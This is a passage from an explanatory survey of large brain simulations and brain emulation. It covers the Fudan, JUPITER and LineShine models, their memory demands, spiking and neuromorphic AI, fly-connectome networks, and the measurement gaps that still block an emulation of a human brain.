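where the sum covers every other voxel c. For example, if the scan gives voxel a values of 6, 3 and 1 for three other voxels and zero for the rest, then 60% of its long-range connections involve the first, 30% the second and 10% the third. The program chooses the individual neurons at random. The scan can't show which neurons connect, or even which way the signals travel, as the researchers acknowledge.

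The researchers gave neurons in the cortex an average of 1,000 incoming synapses and those in the cerebellum 100, although a human neuron can have as many as 10,000. These averages imply about 24 trillion connections, half the reported number. The most likely explanation is that the team counted each connection twice, once for each of two receptor types, but this is an inference from the arithmetic.

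### Fitting the model to a brain scanner

The team fitted the model to functional MRI (fMRI), which measures how the oxygen level of the blood changes as neurons become more or less active. The network has trillions of synaptic strengths, far too many to estimate one by one. The researchers therefore assumed that all neurons of one type in one voxel draw their strengths from a shared distribution, and estimated only the settings of each distribution. They did this in a loop:

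1. They ran several copies of the network with different settings.
2. They added up the spikes in each voxel and used a standard model of blood flow to calculate the signal that a scanner would measure.
3. An algorithm compared this signal with Feng's scan and moved the settings toward a better match.
4. They repeated the process for the next scan, 0.8 seconds later.

They used a network of 200 million neurons for this, then drew the synaptic strengths for the full 86 billion from the fitted distributions.

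While Feng was at rest, the simulated and real signals had an average correlation of 0.93. The algorithm kept adjusting the model to follow the same signal it was scored on, which makes the high correlation less impressive. The researchers also offset the signals by two scans to get the best match. The result shows that the algorithm can make the network follow the real signal, but not that the network would behave like Feng's brain without these adjustments.

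A second experiment is a better test. Feng's team scanned one of the paper's authors while he looked at 30 pictures and rated how pleasant each one was. The algorithm fitted only the main visual area to the recording, and the rest of the network kept its resting settings. The simulated and real signals had an average correlation of 0.53 across the brain, so they shared about 28% of their variation. The 2023 paper reports a correlation of over 0.65 for this kind of task, or about 42% shared variation. Regions with more connections to the visual area matched better, which suggests that the activity spread partly along the measured fibres.

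The researchers also predicted the man's ratings from the simulated activity, with a correlation of 0.575. With only 30 pictures, the true value could plausibly lie anywhere between about 0.27 and 0.77. The brain model received a signal reconstructed from the man's own visual cortex rather than the pictures themselves, and a separate statistical model, trained on his real brain activity, converted the brain model's output into ratings. The researchers describe the brain model as having performed the task, but the information about his preferences could already have been in the input. They could check this by trying to predict the ratings from the visual area alone.

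None of these correlations shows that the model needs 86 billion neurons. Lu and colleagues found that enlarging the fitted network left the scanner signal almost unchanged, so researchers can't use the signal to distinguish a network of 200 million neurons from one 430 times larger. A later study, *Optimal signal transmission and timescale diversity in a model of human brain* (2024), uses the same kind of model with only 9.45 million neurons. The full-sized version mainly demonstrates the capacity of the computer, and the team measured its speed in a run of four simulated seconds.

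### The JUPITER plan

In late 2025, Diesmann's group and its Italian partners presented software for simulating a network the size of the human cortex on JUPITER, the exascale computer at Jülich. Tangermann wrote in *Scientists Preparing to Simulate Human Brain on Supercomputer* that the team had shown that a network of 20 billion neurons and 100 trillion connections could run on the machine.

The largest network that Golosio, Tiddia and colleagues actually ran in *Scalable Construction of Spiking Neural Networks using up to thousands of GPUs* (2025) had 230 million neurons and 2.59 trillion synapses. It used 1,024 GPUs of Leonardo, an Italian supercomputer whose operator limits the size of runs. The neurons were connected at random, with 11,250 inputs each.

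To estimate what a larger machine could do, the researchers had each of four GPUs build a small share of a huge network, as if thousands of other GPUs were building the rest. These tests measured how much memory each share takes and how long it takes to build, but they did not simulate neural activity. The JUPITER figures are extrapolated from these tests. The planned network would have about 60% of the estimated 164 trillion synapses in the neocortex.

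Golosio and colleagues also ran a more realistic model, which has 4.13 million neurons and covers 32 vision-related areas of a macaque's cortex. The new software built it in 55 seconds instead of 686, and each simulated second took about 15 seconds to run. Diesmann plans to combine models of smaller regions in the same way for the human brain. The software can't yet load a measured connectome from a file efficiently, or add and remove synapses during a run spread over many GPUs, and Golosio and colleagues leave both for later.

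Diesmann wants such large networks because, he says, they "can do qualitatively different things than small ones". If he is right, researchers can learn what those things are only by running the networks. Thomas Nowotny of the University of Sussex, quoted in the same article, doubts that they would learn much. He said researchers may be able to make simulations "of the size of a brain", but "we can't make simulations of the brain".

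### 100 trillion synapses on LineShine

In September 2026 a Chinese team reported simulating 86 billion neurons and 100 trillion synapses, the size that Diesmann's group had projected (Feng, Lyu and colleagues, 2026, *CerebroSim*). They used 18,432 of the 22,680 nodes, or separate computers, that make up LineShine, an exascale machine in Shenzhen. Like the Fudan team, they used MRI to set the number of neurons in each voxel and the connections between voxels. They report how efficiently the program used the machine but not how many seconds it needed for each simulated second, so its speed is hard to compare with the Fudan model's.

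The main difficulty was communication between processors. A neuron's spike has to reach cells that may be on thousands of other processors, and the messages average only 357 bytes. A supercomputer's network works best with messages of several thousand bytes, so sending these one at a time would use less than 5% of its capacity. The team's program bundles messages that are going the same way. A real spike also takes time to travel along an axon, so the simulated spike isn't due immediately, and the program can send it while the processors are calculating something else.

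This is a considerable engineering achievement, but Feng and colleagues offer little evidence that the model behaves like a brain. They show the spikes of 5,638 neurons from four voxels in a "normal" network and an "epileptic" one, and describe how the patterns differ. They also acknowledge an "apparent mismatch" between the output of spiking simulations and fMRI signals. Their claim that the program makes human brain models practical for studying brain disorders is therefore premature. The team also left out plasticity, the change in synapses with experience, because too little is known about it to set its parameters across a whole brain.

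### How much memory a human-scale network needs

A minimal record of a synapse in memory has to identify the neuron it leads to, which takes 37 bits for 86 billion neurons, or 5 bytes rounded up. Its strength could take another 4 bytes and its delay 1, for a total of 10 bytes per synapse. At that size, 100 trillion synapses would need 1 petabyte (1,000 terabytes), and 1,000 trillion would need 10 petabytes.

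Actual programs have usually needed more memory per synapse. The table estimates this figure by dividing each machine's memory by the number of synapses in its network. The estimates are rough because the memory also holds neurons and spikes.

| Simulation | Memory (terabytes) | Synapses (trillions) | Bytes per synapse |
|---|---|---|---|
| IBM, 2009 | 144 | 8.9 | 16 |
| K computer, 2013 | 1,330 | 10.4 | 128 |
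| Fudan | 224 (GPUs only) | 47.8 | 5 |
| Leonardo, 2025 | 66 (GPUs only) | 2.59 | 25 |
| LineShine, 2026 | 2,650 | 100 | 27 |

The LineShine row is for the smallest part of the machine that could hold the network, 4,608 nodes with 576 gigabytes each. The whole machine has about 13 petabytes. At 27 bytes per synapse, 100 trillion synapses take up about a fifth of that, but 1,000 trillion would need about 27 petabytes, twice the machine's capacity. So a present-day computer can hold a simple network at the low end of the human range, but one at the high end would fit only if the program stored each synapse in fewer bytes.

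Feng and colleagues also found a way to avoid storing synapses. Their program chooses each neuron's connections with a random number generator, which gives the same results whenever it starts from the same number. The program can therefore discard the connections and regenerate them each time the neuron fires. In a test on a small part of the network, this method and a more compact index cut memory use to 22% of the original.

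The method works only because the connections are random and never change. In a real brain, synapses hold much of what a person has learned, and no short formula can regenerate them. A simulation with measured wiring, or one that learned, would have to store every synapse. An emulation of a particular person therefore could not use the method that makes the largest networks easier to run.

Speed would matter more if such a network could learn. The Fudan model runs 65 times slower than real time, so it would need 65 years of computing to simulate one year of experience. Models with far fewer neurons can be slow too. According to *Mechanistic bridges from receptors to whole-brain dynamics*, simulating ten seconds of activity in a model of one human hemisphere, with millions of neurons, takes about 200 hours of processor time, spread over 768 cores.

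### The human tissue mapped so far

Even with unlimited memory, researchers would have to set almost all the connections in a human-scale model by a rule or a guess, because they have measured almost no human wiring. The largest sample of human brain mapped at the level of synapses is about one cubic millimetre of cortex. The cortex in the Fudan model has 19,570 voxels, each 27 times that volume, so the sample is about one part in 500,000 of the cortex.

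Researchers would also have to store electron microscope images of the whole brain, which would take up more space than the list of synapses produced from them. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that the data can reach an exabyte, or 1,000 petabytes, even for a small mammal's brain. They describe the human-scale simulations on GPU clusters as feasibility studies with simplified biology.

### Stanford's Digital Brain Project

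On 2 November 2026 Stanford University announced that it will build a digital twin of the human brain, like Wang and colleagues' model of mouse visual cortex. The model isn't meant to have as many neurons as the brain. According to The Transmitter's *Stanford initiative aims to build digital twin of human* (2026), the team plans to train it on about 14,000 hours of brain imaging, collected from roughly 100 people over five years. Private donors, including the venture capitalist Mark Stevens and his wife Mary, are paying for the work, but Stanford hasn't disclosed the amount.

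The researchers will use two kinds of scanner. A powerful form of fMRI shows where activity occurs to within about a millimetre, but it measures blood flow, which changes too slowly to show precisely when. Magnetoencephalography, which detects the brain's magnetic fields, shows when activity occurs to within a millisecond, but is less precise about where. In the first of ten planned rounds of experiments, volunteers will watch and listen to natural scenes, make memory judgements and describe what they experienced. The team will then test the model on conditions it wasn't trained on and on other groups' data, and compare it with much simpler models to see whether it predicts anything they miss.

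The Transmitter reports that questions remain about the project's scientific usefulness and whether it can succeed. The project's most doubtful idea is "super-resolution", as the Wu Tsai Neurosciences Institute's *Stanford Digital Brain Project* (2026) calls it. The researchers hypothesise that a model forced to match both kinds of recording, as well as people's behaviour, will reveal brain activity in finer detail than either scanner can, rivalling electrodes inside the brain. At the density in the Fudan model, a cubic millimetre of cortex contains about 31,000 neurons, and a great many of their possible firing patterns would produce the same scanner readings. Combining the recordings would rule out some of those patterns, but probably not enough to identify what individual neurons are doing. The team could test the hypothesis by comparing the model's predictions with recordings from patients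 who already have electrodes in their brains for medical reasons.

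## What brain simulation has contributed to artificial intelligence

Brain simulations have so far contributed very little to artificial intelligence (AI). Neuroscience has contributed much more, but mainly through experiments and theories that are decades older than the large simulations. Neuromorphic chips, whose circuits behave like spiking neurons, can run brain simulations, but engineers also use them to run AI models that are not based on a brain's wiring.

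### Ideas that came from neuroscience

The artificial neuron dates from 1943, when Warren McCulloch and Walter Pitts used mathematical logic to describe a nerve cell as a unit that adds up its inputs and switches on if the total reaches a threshold. The units in modern networks still add up weighted inputs, but most produce a graded output instead of switching on or off.

Convolution, which made computers good at recognising images, came from experiments on cats. Around 1960 David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel recorded single neurons in the visual cortex. They found "simple cells", which responded to an edge at a particular angle and place, and "complex cells", which responded to the same edge anywhere within a small region. They proposed that each complex cell combines signals from several simple cells. In 1980 Kunihiko Fukushima built an artificial network that alternated layers of simple and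 complex cells, and in 1989 Yann LeCun and colleagues trained a similar network to read handwritten digits.

A convolutional network detects the same feature everywhere in an image by reusing one small set of weights. A detector that examines patches of three by three pixels needs nine weights, while connecting every pixel of a 28 by 28 image to every unit of an equally large layer would take 614,656. A brain can't reuse weights this way, because each synapse is a separate physical object, so engineers adapted an idea about the visual cortex to suit computers.

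Reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from rewards, owes much to psychologists' experiments on animals. In the 1980s Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto developed a version in which the program corrects its predictions of future reward by the error

δ = r + γ · V(s′) − V(s)

Here V(s) is the program's estimate of the reward to come from its previous situation, V(s′) is its estimate from the new situation, r is the reward it has just received, and γ discounts later rewards. In the 1990s neuroscientists found that the firing of dopamine neurons in monkeys largely matches this error, so a theory from AI helped to explain the brain.

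The closest thing to an exception is the Legendre Memory Unit, published in 2019 by Chris Eliasmith's group, which also built Spaun. The unit lets a network keep a compressed record of its recent input. Other researchers later derived it as a special case of a more general method, and that method led to a family of alternatives to the transformer, the network design behind most language models. But the unit came from the mathematics the group uses to design brain models, not from running a large simulation.

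### How present AI systems acquire their abilities

Today's AI systems learn mainly by gradient descent. Developers start with random weights, give the network an example, and measure how wrong its answer is with a number called the loss, L. They then change every weight w a little in the direction that reduces the loss:

w_new = w − η · dL/dw

The derivative dL/dw is how fast the loss changes as the weight changes, and η sets the size of the step. Suppose a network has one weight, currently 1, and multiplies its input by that weight. For an input of 2, the right answer is 6, but the network answers 2. If the loss is the squared error, it is 16, and its derivative is 2 × (2 − 6) × 2 = −16. With η at 0.05, the weight rises to 1.8 and the answer to 3.6, which cuts the loss to 5.76. A language model learns the same way from enormous amounts of text, but has billions of weights and predicts the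 next piece of a word.

Brain emulators measure a brain's connections and hope that the right behaviour will follow from them, whereas AI developers start with the behaviour they want and let training find the connections. Asimov Press' *Building Brains on a Computer* compares language models to aeroplanes, which fly without copying a bird's feathers or muscles.

### How neuromorphic chips compute

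An ordinary processor spends much of its time and energy moving data to and from a separate memory. A neuromorphic chip keeps each neuron's state next to the weights of its synapses and computes only when a spike arrives. Most neurons are silent at any moment, so this can save a lot of energy.

The best-known neuromorphic chips simulate neurons in different ways. IBM's TrueNorth, from 2014, had a million neurons in fixed digital circuits. SpiNNaker, from the University of Manchester, runs neuron models as software on large numbers of small conventional processors, which makes it slower but more flexible. BrainScaleS, from Heidelberg, uses analogue circuits whose voltages follow the neuron equations at a thousand or more times the speed of living cells.

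Intel's Loihi 2 holds up to a million neurons and 120 million synapses, and users can program the neuron model. In 2024 Intel combined 1,152 of these chips in a machine called Hala Point, which has 1.15 billion neurons, according to *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (2026). A human brain has about 75 times as many.

IBM's later chip, NorthPole, still keeps memory beside the computing circuits but isn't strictly a spiking chip. On image recognition it was up to five times as energy-efficient as Nvidia's H100, a processor widely used for AI. This suggests that some of the benefit of brain-like hardware comes from where the memory is placed, not from spikes.

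### Why spiking networks are hard to train

Spikes reduce the arithmetic a neural network needs. Suppose a neuron has three inputs with weights of 0.2, −0.5 and 0.4. In an ordinary network, the inputs can take a range of values, and the network multiplies each one by its weight and adds the results. If the inputs are spikes and only the first and third input neurons fire, the chip adds 0.2 and 0.4 without multiplying and skips the second input.

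But spikes make gradient descent difficult. A neuron's output jumps from 0 to 1 at its threshold, where the derivative doesn't exist. Almost everywhere else, a small change in a weight doesn't change the output, so the derivative is zero and doesn't show which way to adjust the weight.

Researchers usually get around this in one of two ways. They can train the spiking network directly, treating the sudden jump as a smooth slope when calculating derivatives. This "surrogate gradient" is only approximate, and training takes a lot of computation because the algorithm has to follow the network through many time steps. They can also train a conventional network and convert it into a spiking one. Older conversions represented each number by how often a neuron fired, which took many time steps to do accurately.

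Direct training and conversion have both improved. On ImageNet, a test in which a program sorts photographs into 1,000 categories, an early directly trained spiking transformer got 74.8% right, and more recent ones have passed 80%, according to *Adaptive Spiking Neurons for Vision and Language Modeling* (2026). Conversion gives higher scores. In *A New Perspective on ANN-to-SNN Conversion*, Gu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) report that a converted network scored 89.63% in two time steps, the same as the original.

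Their method uses the word "spike" loosely. To represent 1.4, a neuron fires a spike worth 1, skips the one worth a half, and fires one worth a quarter, for a total of 1.25. This pattern of firing and silence matches the first three digits of 1.4 in binary. The version that scored 89.63% reads three binary digits at a time, so each of its spikes can take any value from 0 to 7. This clever piece of engineering is closer to rounding numbers to save space than to how neurons signal.

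Spiking language models lag further behind conventional ones. In *Spike-driven Large Language Model*, Xu, Qiu and colleagues (2026) converted Llama 2, which Meta released in 2023, into a spiking model. The smaller version's average score on six question-answering tests fell from 70.4% to 66.4%. Gu and colleagues kept almost all of Llama 2's accuracy on a similar set of tests, but they used their less brain-like spikes. In both cases the ability came from the original model, which Meta had trained by gradient descent.

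### Whether spiking networks save energy

Xu and colleagues estimate that their smaller spiking model uses 0.67 joules, about 1/47 of the 31.77 joules the original uses. A conventional version of Llama 2 that also stores its numbers at low precision is a fairer comparison. It used an estimated 3.97 joules, about six times as much as the spiking model, and was less accurate, scoring 59.7%.

These figures, however, are calculated, not measured on a chip. Gu and colleagues also calculated their figures, and ran their networks on an ordinary graphics processor. They report that their method sends 40.6% as many bits between layers as a network that uses 32-bit numbers. But the language models they converted already used 16-bit numbers, so sending 13 bits instead saves only about 19%.

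Estimates that count only arithmetic can also miss most of the energy a network uses. *All in one timestep* (2025) cites an estimate that synaptic operations account for 1% of the total energy in one spiking image network. *The Enduring Dominance of Deep Neural Networks* (2025) reports that when Yan and colleagues included memory and data movement, they found that spiking networks used less energy than low-precision conventional ones only under strict conditions, such as neurons firing in fewer than 6.4% of time steps. Xu's smaller model has a firing rate of about 22%. The 6.4% limit depends on assumptions about the hardware and the type of spike, so it may not apply exactly to this model, but the gap is large enough to make the estimated energy saving doubtful.

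Some theoretical work is more favourable to spiking networks. *Towards an Expressivity-Normalized Energy-Demand Comparison of ANNs and SNNs* (Kranzlmüller, Esser and Kutyniok, 2026) compared simple spiking and conventional networks of equal capacity on data that changes over time, and concluded that conventional networks are more energy-efficient only in specific circumstances. Neuromorphic chips may therefore suit continuous signals such as sound and movement better than photographs.

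Tests on actual chips show smaller gains than the most optimistic calculations. In *Neuromorphic Principles for Efficient Large Language Models on Intel Loihi 2*, Abreu, Zhu and colleagues (2025) adapted a language model with 370 million weights to the Loihi 2 chip. In preliminary results, it produced text up to three times as fast as transformer models on a small graphics processor, with half the energy. The comparison involved different models as well as different chips, so the chip may not account for all of the gain.

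*A Spiking Sequence Generator for Polar Trajectories on Neuromorphic Hardware* (2026) describes a test of SpiNNaker2, the successor to SpiNNaker, on a small spiking network. A graphics processor used 15 to 18 joules for the whole simulation, and ordinary processors used 2.1 to 2.6. SpiNNaker2 was clearly faster and used less energy, but its advantage shrank once the researchers counted communication with the chip.

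### Networks with a fly's wiring

A more direct way to learn from a brain is to give an artificial network the connections of a real one. In *Biological Processing Units*, Yu, Qin and colleagues (2025) used the connections of a fruit fly larva's brain, which has about 3,000 neurons. They kept these connections fixed and trained only the links into and out of them. The network recognised 98% of handwritten digits, against 97% for another artificial network with the same number of trained weights. On CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten categories, the scores were 58% and 52%. Both CIFAR-10 scores are poor by current standards, since low-precision conventional networks can exceed 96%.

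The larval network also solved chess puzzles, with up to 91.7% accuracy. But the researchers trained a separate network to read the board, and the best score also relied on searching through possible moves, as standard chess programs do. They didn't test a rewired version of the larva's brain, so it is unclear how much the wiring contributed to any of these results.

In *A Drosophila Whole-Connectome Network Can Learn Human-Designed Cognitive Tasks*, Cho, Kang and Kim (2026) used the map of the male fly's brain and nerve cord, which has 25.6 million connections between neurons. They kept the pattern of connections but set the strengths at random and then trained them all. One network learned to add whole numbers with sums up to 100. Another received signals from the fly's legs, such as pressure on one leg followed by movement of another, and had to match these events to a description that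 gave them in the right order. Guessing would have been correct about 17% of the time on this task.

In *Structure alone supports efficient visual computation in the Drosophila visual system*, Correig-Fraga, Guimerà and Sales-Pardo (2026) connected a female fly's brain map to a model of its eye and trained the combined model on tasks such as telling circles from stars. The locomotion study, *Whole-Brain Connectomic Graph Model Enables Whole-Body Locomotion Control in Fruit Fly*, also tested a stricter control than a random network, a rewired network in which each neuron kept its number of connections. The table compares the real and rewired networks in these three studies.

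| Test | Real wiring | Rewired |
|---|---|---|
| Addition | 92.8% correct | 67.9% correct |
| Matching events to descriptions | 61.6% correct | 44.2% correct |
| Telling circles from stars | 64% correct | 70% correct |
| Steering a simulated fly through a sharp turn | 8.3° error | 13.6° error |

Cho and colleagues provide the strongest evidence that the fly's wiring can help with a task unrelated to its life. In a larger version of the description test, the network with the real wiring scored 71.4%, while the best of 20 rewired networks scored 58.9%. The advantage may come from two-way links, since about 30% of the fly's connections have a partner running in the opposite direction, compared with 0.5% in the rewired networks. If so, engineers could add such links to any network without a connectome. The result is also modest, because the network needed 25.6 million trained weights to do arithmetic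 that a pocket calculator does without error.

The shape test suggests the opposite. The best networks in that study had many long connections, which let signals spread across the whole brain in a few steps. Even a random network with the same total wiring length, but fewer and longer connections, did better than the fly's. The fly's wiring outperformed only networks that kept its mix of short and long connections. Short connections benefit a fly because it has to grow its wiring and supply it with energy. Software doesn't, so an arrangement that is efficient for an insect may be an unnecessary restriction in a computer program.

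The earlier finding that the advantage of real wiring disappears under fair controls is less decisive than it looks. *Topological Sensitivity in Connectome-Constrained Neural Networks* compared the networks after only five or ten training steps, and its rewiring changed at most a third of the connections. Cho and colleagues changed more than 99% of the connections and trained for much longer. So a fly's wiring seems to help on some tasks, but nobody has shown that it improves a competitive AI system.

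### What AI has given brain research

AI has helped brain research much more than brain simulation has helped AI. The most important example is the software that traces neurons through electron microscope images. It is trained by gradient descent and often uses convolutional networks, which were inspired by Hubel and Wiesel's experiments. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that this software and faster microscopes have cut the cost of mapping a neuron from about $16,500 for the original worm connectome to roughly $100 in recent work on larval zebrafish.

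AI has also begun to correct its own tracing errors, which used to be almost entirely a job for people. According to Asimov Press, Google's PATHFINDER can check about 67,200 cubic micrometres of tissue an hour. At that rate, checking a cubic millimetre would take about 15,000 hours, or 20 months of continuous running.

Modellers also use gradient descent to fit brain models, including Lappalainen and colleagues' model of the fly's visual system and the digital twin of mouse visual cortex.

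### AI and brain simulations on a cognitive test

The difference in cognitive performance is now very large. In September 2026 the ARC Prize Foundation reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar game-like puzzles in which players must work out the rules and the goal without instructions. People can solve all of the puzzles.

Astra scored 62.7% with the foundation's Standard harness, the software that passes each puzzle to a model and carries out its moves. It scored 99.9% with a different harness that used OpenAI's own features for managing the model's memory. The Standard figure is better for comparing models. The best model scored about 0.5% when the test came out in March, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 scored 30.2% in July.

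No brain simulation appears to have a published score on ARC-AGI-3. Most couldn't attempt it, because they have no way to take in a puzzle, remember what they have tried and choose a move. Spaun comes closest, having completed number patterns modelled on an intelligence test, but its designers would have to add the new task. Engineers could also train a connectome on the puzzles, as they did with video games, but as with the games, it would be unclear how much the wiring contributed.

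### Whether AI still needs lessons from the brain

Anthony Zador and colleagues proposed the embodied Turing test in 2023, arguing that AI developers still have a lot to learn from animals. AI had become good at language and board games, but not at the skills that animals have evolved over more than 500 million years, such as moving through a changing world and coping with surprises. They expected human-like intelligence to depend on these older abilities. Brains are also worth studying for their energy efficiency, since a human brain runs on less than 20 watts.

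The locomotion study gives this view some support. The controller with a fly's wiring steered more accurately than a standard artificial network with more trained weights. But the controller first learned to walk by imitating a conventional network, which suggests that the wiring made learning easier but didn't replace it.

The rapid rise in ARC-AGI-3 scores counts against the broader claim that AI needs animal-like foundations before it can solve unfamiliar problems. It doesn't refute Zador's narrower point, because the test takes place on a screen, so a program can do well on it without being able to cross a cluttered room.

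Some writers on AI risk think neuroscience could help AI too much. They argue that before anyone completes a human emulation, researchers would produce partial ones, such as an accurate model of how neurons learn or of how a piece of cortex works. Any partial emulation that came close to human thought would contain some of what makes people intelligent, and AI companies have the money and expertise to use it. They could build more powerful machines long before anyone finished an emulation that shared human values. Filling the gaps in an emulation with machine learning would add to the risk, because training can make a model more capable without making it more human.

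People who make this argument can accept that brain simulation has given AI little so far, since on their view the simulations have not yet captured anything powerful enough for AI to borrow. One reply is that researchers could copy a brain without understanding it, and so learn no useful principles. This seems unlikely in practice, because a team would have to build and test models of neurons and small circuits before it could trust a model of a whole brain. Another suggestion is to leave learning out of the emulation, but that would make it much less useful.

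The argument is stronger for research on how synapses change than for mapping them. In the fly experiments, engineers were able to train networks on a complete wiring diagram within weeks of its publication, but this brought no large gain in ability. Discovering how brains learn so much from so few examples could bring a larger gain, because AI developers might be able to use the discovery without a connectome.

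## What a human brain emulation still lacks, and when forecasters expect one

Nobody has yet accurately emulated any animal's brain. Zanichelli and colleagues conclude in the web edition of their survey that the main obstacle is a shortage of good experimental data, not hardware or algorithms. The shortage is worst for the human brain, because known methods can't measure a large, opaque brain the way they measure a worm's or a young fish's.

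### Recording every neuron at once

To build and check an emulation, researchers would ideally record every neuron in a brain, spike by spike, for hours or days. According to Zanichelli and colleagues, no method has recorded more than 90% of any animal's neurons at once precisely enough to distinguish individual spikes.

Larval zebrafish come closest to having activity recorded across the whole brain. A larva's brain has about 100,000 neurons in less than a tenth of a cubic millimetre, and it is transparent enough to image with a microscope. Calcium imaging can cover about 80% of the brain, but only at roughly one picture a second. Some motor neurons in zebrafish embryos fire bursts at 40 to 50 spikes a second, so dozens of spikes can occur between one picture and the next.

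Voltage imaging is faster. It uses fluorescent molecules in the cell's membrane that respond to the voltage itself. In 2023 a team used it to record a quarter to a third of a larval zebrafish's neurons more than 200 times a second, though the team reported data from only one fish. Voltage sensors are dim, and their brightness changes by only 2 to 50% when the voltage changes by 100 mV, while a calcium sensor's signal can change by more than 1,000%. Stronger light would help but damages the cells, so recordings usually last only minutes.

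| Animal and method | Share of neurons recorded at once | Measurements per second |
|---|---|---|
| Roundworm, calcium imaging | about 50% | 1.7 to 6 |
| Larval zebrafish, calcium imaging | about 80% | 1 |
| Larval zebrafish, voltage imaging | 25 to 33% | over 200 |
| Mouse, calcium imaging | about 1% | 1 |

In all the zebrafish recordings in the table, the researchers held the fish's head still. A free larva swims in bursts of up to 10 centimetres a second and turns too quickly for a microscope to follow easily.

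### Why microscopes can't see deep into a mammal's brain

Membranes and proteins in a mouse's brain absorb some of the light that enters the tissue and scatter much of the rest. The deeper a neuron lies, the less light reaches it in focus, and the less of the light it emits returns to the microscope.

An ordinary fluorescence microscope works to a depth of about 0.2 to 0.3 millimetres. A two-photon microscope reaches 0.6 to 0.8 millimetres, partly because it uses infrared light, which scatters less. The sensor molecules also glow only when two photons hit them at almost the same time, which happens mainly at the point of focus, so little stray glow blurs the picture. Three-photon microscopes reach 1 to 1.3 millimetres, but they are slower and heat the brain more.

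A mouse's brain has a volume of about half a cubic centimetre. If it were a cube, its centre would be 4 millimetres from the nearest surface. The centre of a cube with the volume of a human brain, 1,200 cubic centimetres, would be more than 5 centimetres from the nearest surface.

A stronger laser can't make up the difference, because scattering compounds with depth. If the light in focus halved every 0.15 millimetres, about 1% of it would be left at 1 millimetre, but only about one part in 100 million at 4 millimetres. A laser strong enough to compensate would cook the tissue above the target.

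Electrodes avoid the problem, but each one records only the neurons close to it. Recording from a whole human brain would take enough electrodes to badly damage it. Ultrasound travels much further through tissue than light does, and researchers have made gas-filled protein sensors that respond to calcium and scatter sound. The sensors take 3.5 seconds to reach half their full signal, and the images resolve details of about 0.1 millimetres, several times the width of a cell body. In theory, higher frequencies could pick out single neurons in a brain the size of a mouse's.

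Zanichelli and colleagues consider recording every neuron in a human brain "permanently out of reach". No method they describe offers a plausible way to do it, although "permanently" is a strong word for a field that has improved so quickly.

### Inferring function from structure

Mapping doesn't have the same limit, because researchers can photograph a preserved brain for as many years as they need. The builders of a human emulation might therefore have a connectome but very few recordings, and would have to work out what each neuron does from its shape, connections and chemistry.

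There is some evidence that a synapse's strength can be estimated from its size. In 2021 Holler and colleagues measured the strength of synapses in slices of mouse cortex, then examined the same tissue with an electron microscope and found that larger synapses were reliably stronger.

Vishwanathan and colleagues went further in 2024 with about 3,000 neurons and 75,000 synapses from one larval zebrafish's brainstem. The circuit helps the fish hold its eyes in position. They set the strength of the connection from neuron j to neuron i to

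w_ij = n_ij / Σ_k n_ik

where n_ij is the number of synapses from j to i, and the sum counts all the synapses that i receives. If 30 of a neuron's 100 synapses came from one cell, that connection had a strength of 0.3. This very simple model correctly predicted how strongly different groups of neurons respond to eye position, as recorded in 20 other fish. But the researchers already knew a good deal about the circuit, including which neurotransmitters its cells use, and they predicted the behaviour of groups, not of individual cells.

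Zanichelli and colleagues want to extend this approach in stages:

1. Record nearly all the neurons in a small animal while switching chosen ones on and off.
2. Map the same animal's brain, with labels for important molecules such as receptors.
3. Train a model to predict how a neuron behaves from its structure and molecules.
4. Apply the model to a mammal's connectome, checking it wherever recordings exist.

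The last step, applying rules learned from the worm and the fish larva to human cortical cells, is the most doubtful. Many of the worm's neurons don't spike, and a fish larva has no neocortex, so the rules may not hold. Experiments like Holler's on slices of mammal brain could fill part of the gap, but only for the cell types and conditions they cover.

### Parameter degeneracy

Even a complete recording of a circuit's activity may not reveal how the circuit works, because different parameters can produce the same activity. Eve Marder and her colleagues made this problem, called parameter degeneracy, well known among neuroscientists by modelling a small circuit that controls the stomach muscles of crabs and lobsters. Models with very different synapses and ion channels produced nearly the same rhythm.

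A circuit of three neurons is enough to show the problem. Suppose neuron A excites neuron C, neuron B inhibits it, and A and B always fire at the same rate, r. C's voltage then rises above its resting level by

ΔV = (w_A − w_B) · r

where w_A and w_B are the strengths of the two connections. Here are two models of this circuit:

| | w_A | w_B | Rise in C when A and B both fire 20 times a second | Rise in C when only A fires |
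|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 6 mV | 10 mV |
| Model 2 | 1.0 | 0.7 | 6 mV | 20 mV |

The models give the same predictions at every rate as long as A and B fire together, so a researcher could record the circuit for years without learning which model is right. If she silences B, the predictions differ, because a C that needs a rise of 15 mV to fire stays silent in the first model and fires in the second.

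A real brain has trillions of connections, and many of its neurons fire in sync much of the time, so passive recordings leave an enormous number of such ambiguities. An emulation with the wrong settings could seem perfect until it had to simulate a new situation, a drug or an injury. Experiments like the Princeton team's, which stimulated the worm's neurons one at a time, can resolve many of the ambiguities in a small animal, but nobody could do the same for the 86 billion neurons in a human brain.

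A connectome also helps distinguish between the two models. B's connection is 40% as strong as A's in the first model and 70% as strong in the second. If synapse size indicates strength, an electron microscope might show which model is more accurate.

### Learning and chemical signals

A person's synapses change throughout life, but the largest simulations keep theirs fixed or let them vary only briefly. Modellers do have rules for longer-lasting change. In the best-known one, a synapse strengthens if the sending neuron fires shortly before the receiving one, by an amount

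Δw = A · e^(−Δt/τ)

Here Δt is the time between the two spikes, A is the largest possible change, and τ sets how quickly the effect fades as the gap grows. If A is 1% and τ is 20 milliseconds, a 10-millisecond gap strengthens the synapse by 0.6% and a 40-millisecond gap strengthens it by 0.14%. If the receiving neuron fires first, the synapse weakens.

This rule doesn't describe how synapses respond to bursts of spikes or to different firing rates. Better rules exist, but they need more measurements, which are hard to get. Lasting changes to synapses take hours or days and involve long chains of chemical reactions. The microscopes that show every synapse in full detail work only on dead tissue, so they record each synapse at a single moment.

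Neuromodulators are also hard to measure. Researchers have fluorescent sensors that work in larval zebrafish for six signalling chemicals, including dopamine and noradrenaline, but the fish's brain contains more than 100 peptides. Peptides can also act for a long time because the brain lacks the specific means of clearing them that it has for ordinary neurotransmitters. Benzodiazepines, a class of sedatives, show how much this chemistry matters, because they can stop people from forming new memories without first changing which neurons connect.

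Nobody knows which of these details an emulation could safely leave out. The answer affects the mapping as well as the simulation. If a team scanned a human brain and later found that some unmeasured receptor was essential, it couldn't scan the brain again, because the first scan would have destroyed it.

### Testing an emulation

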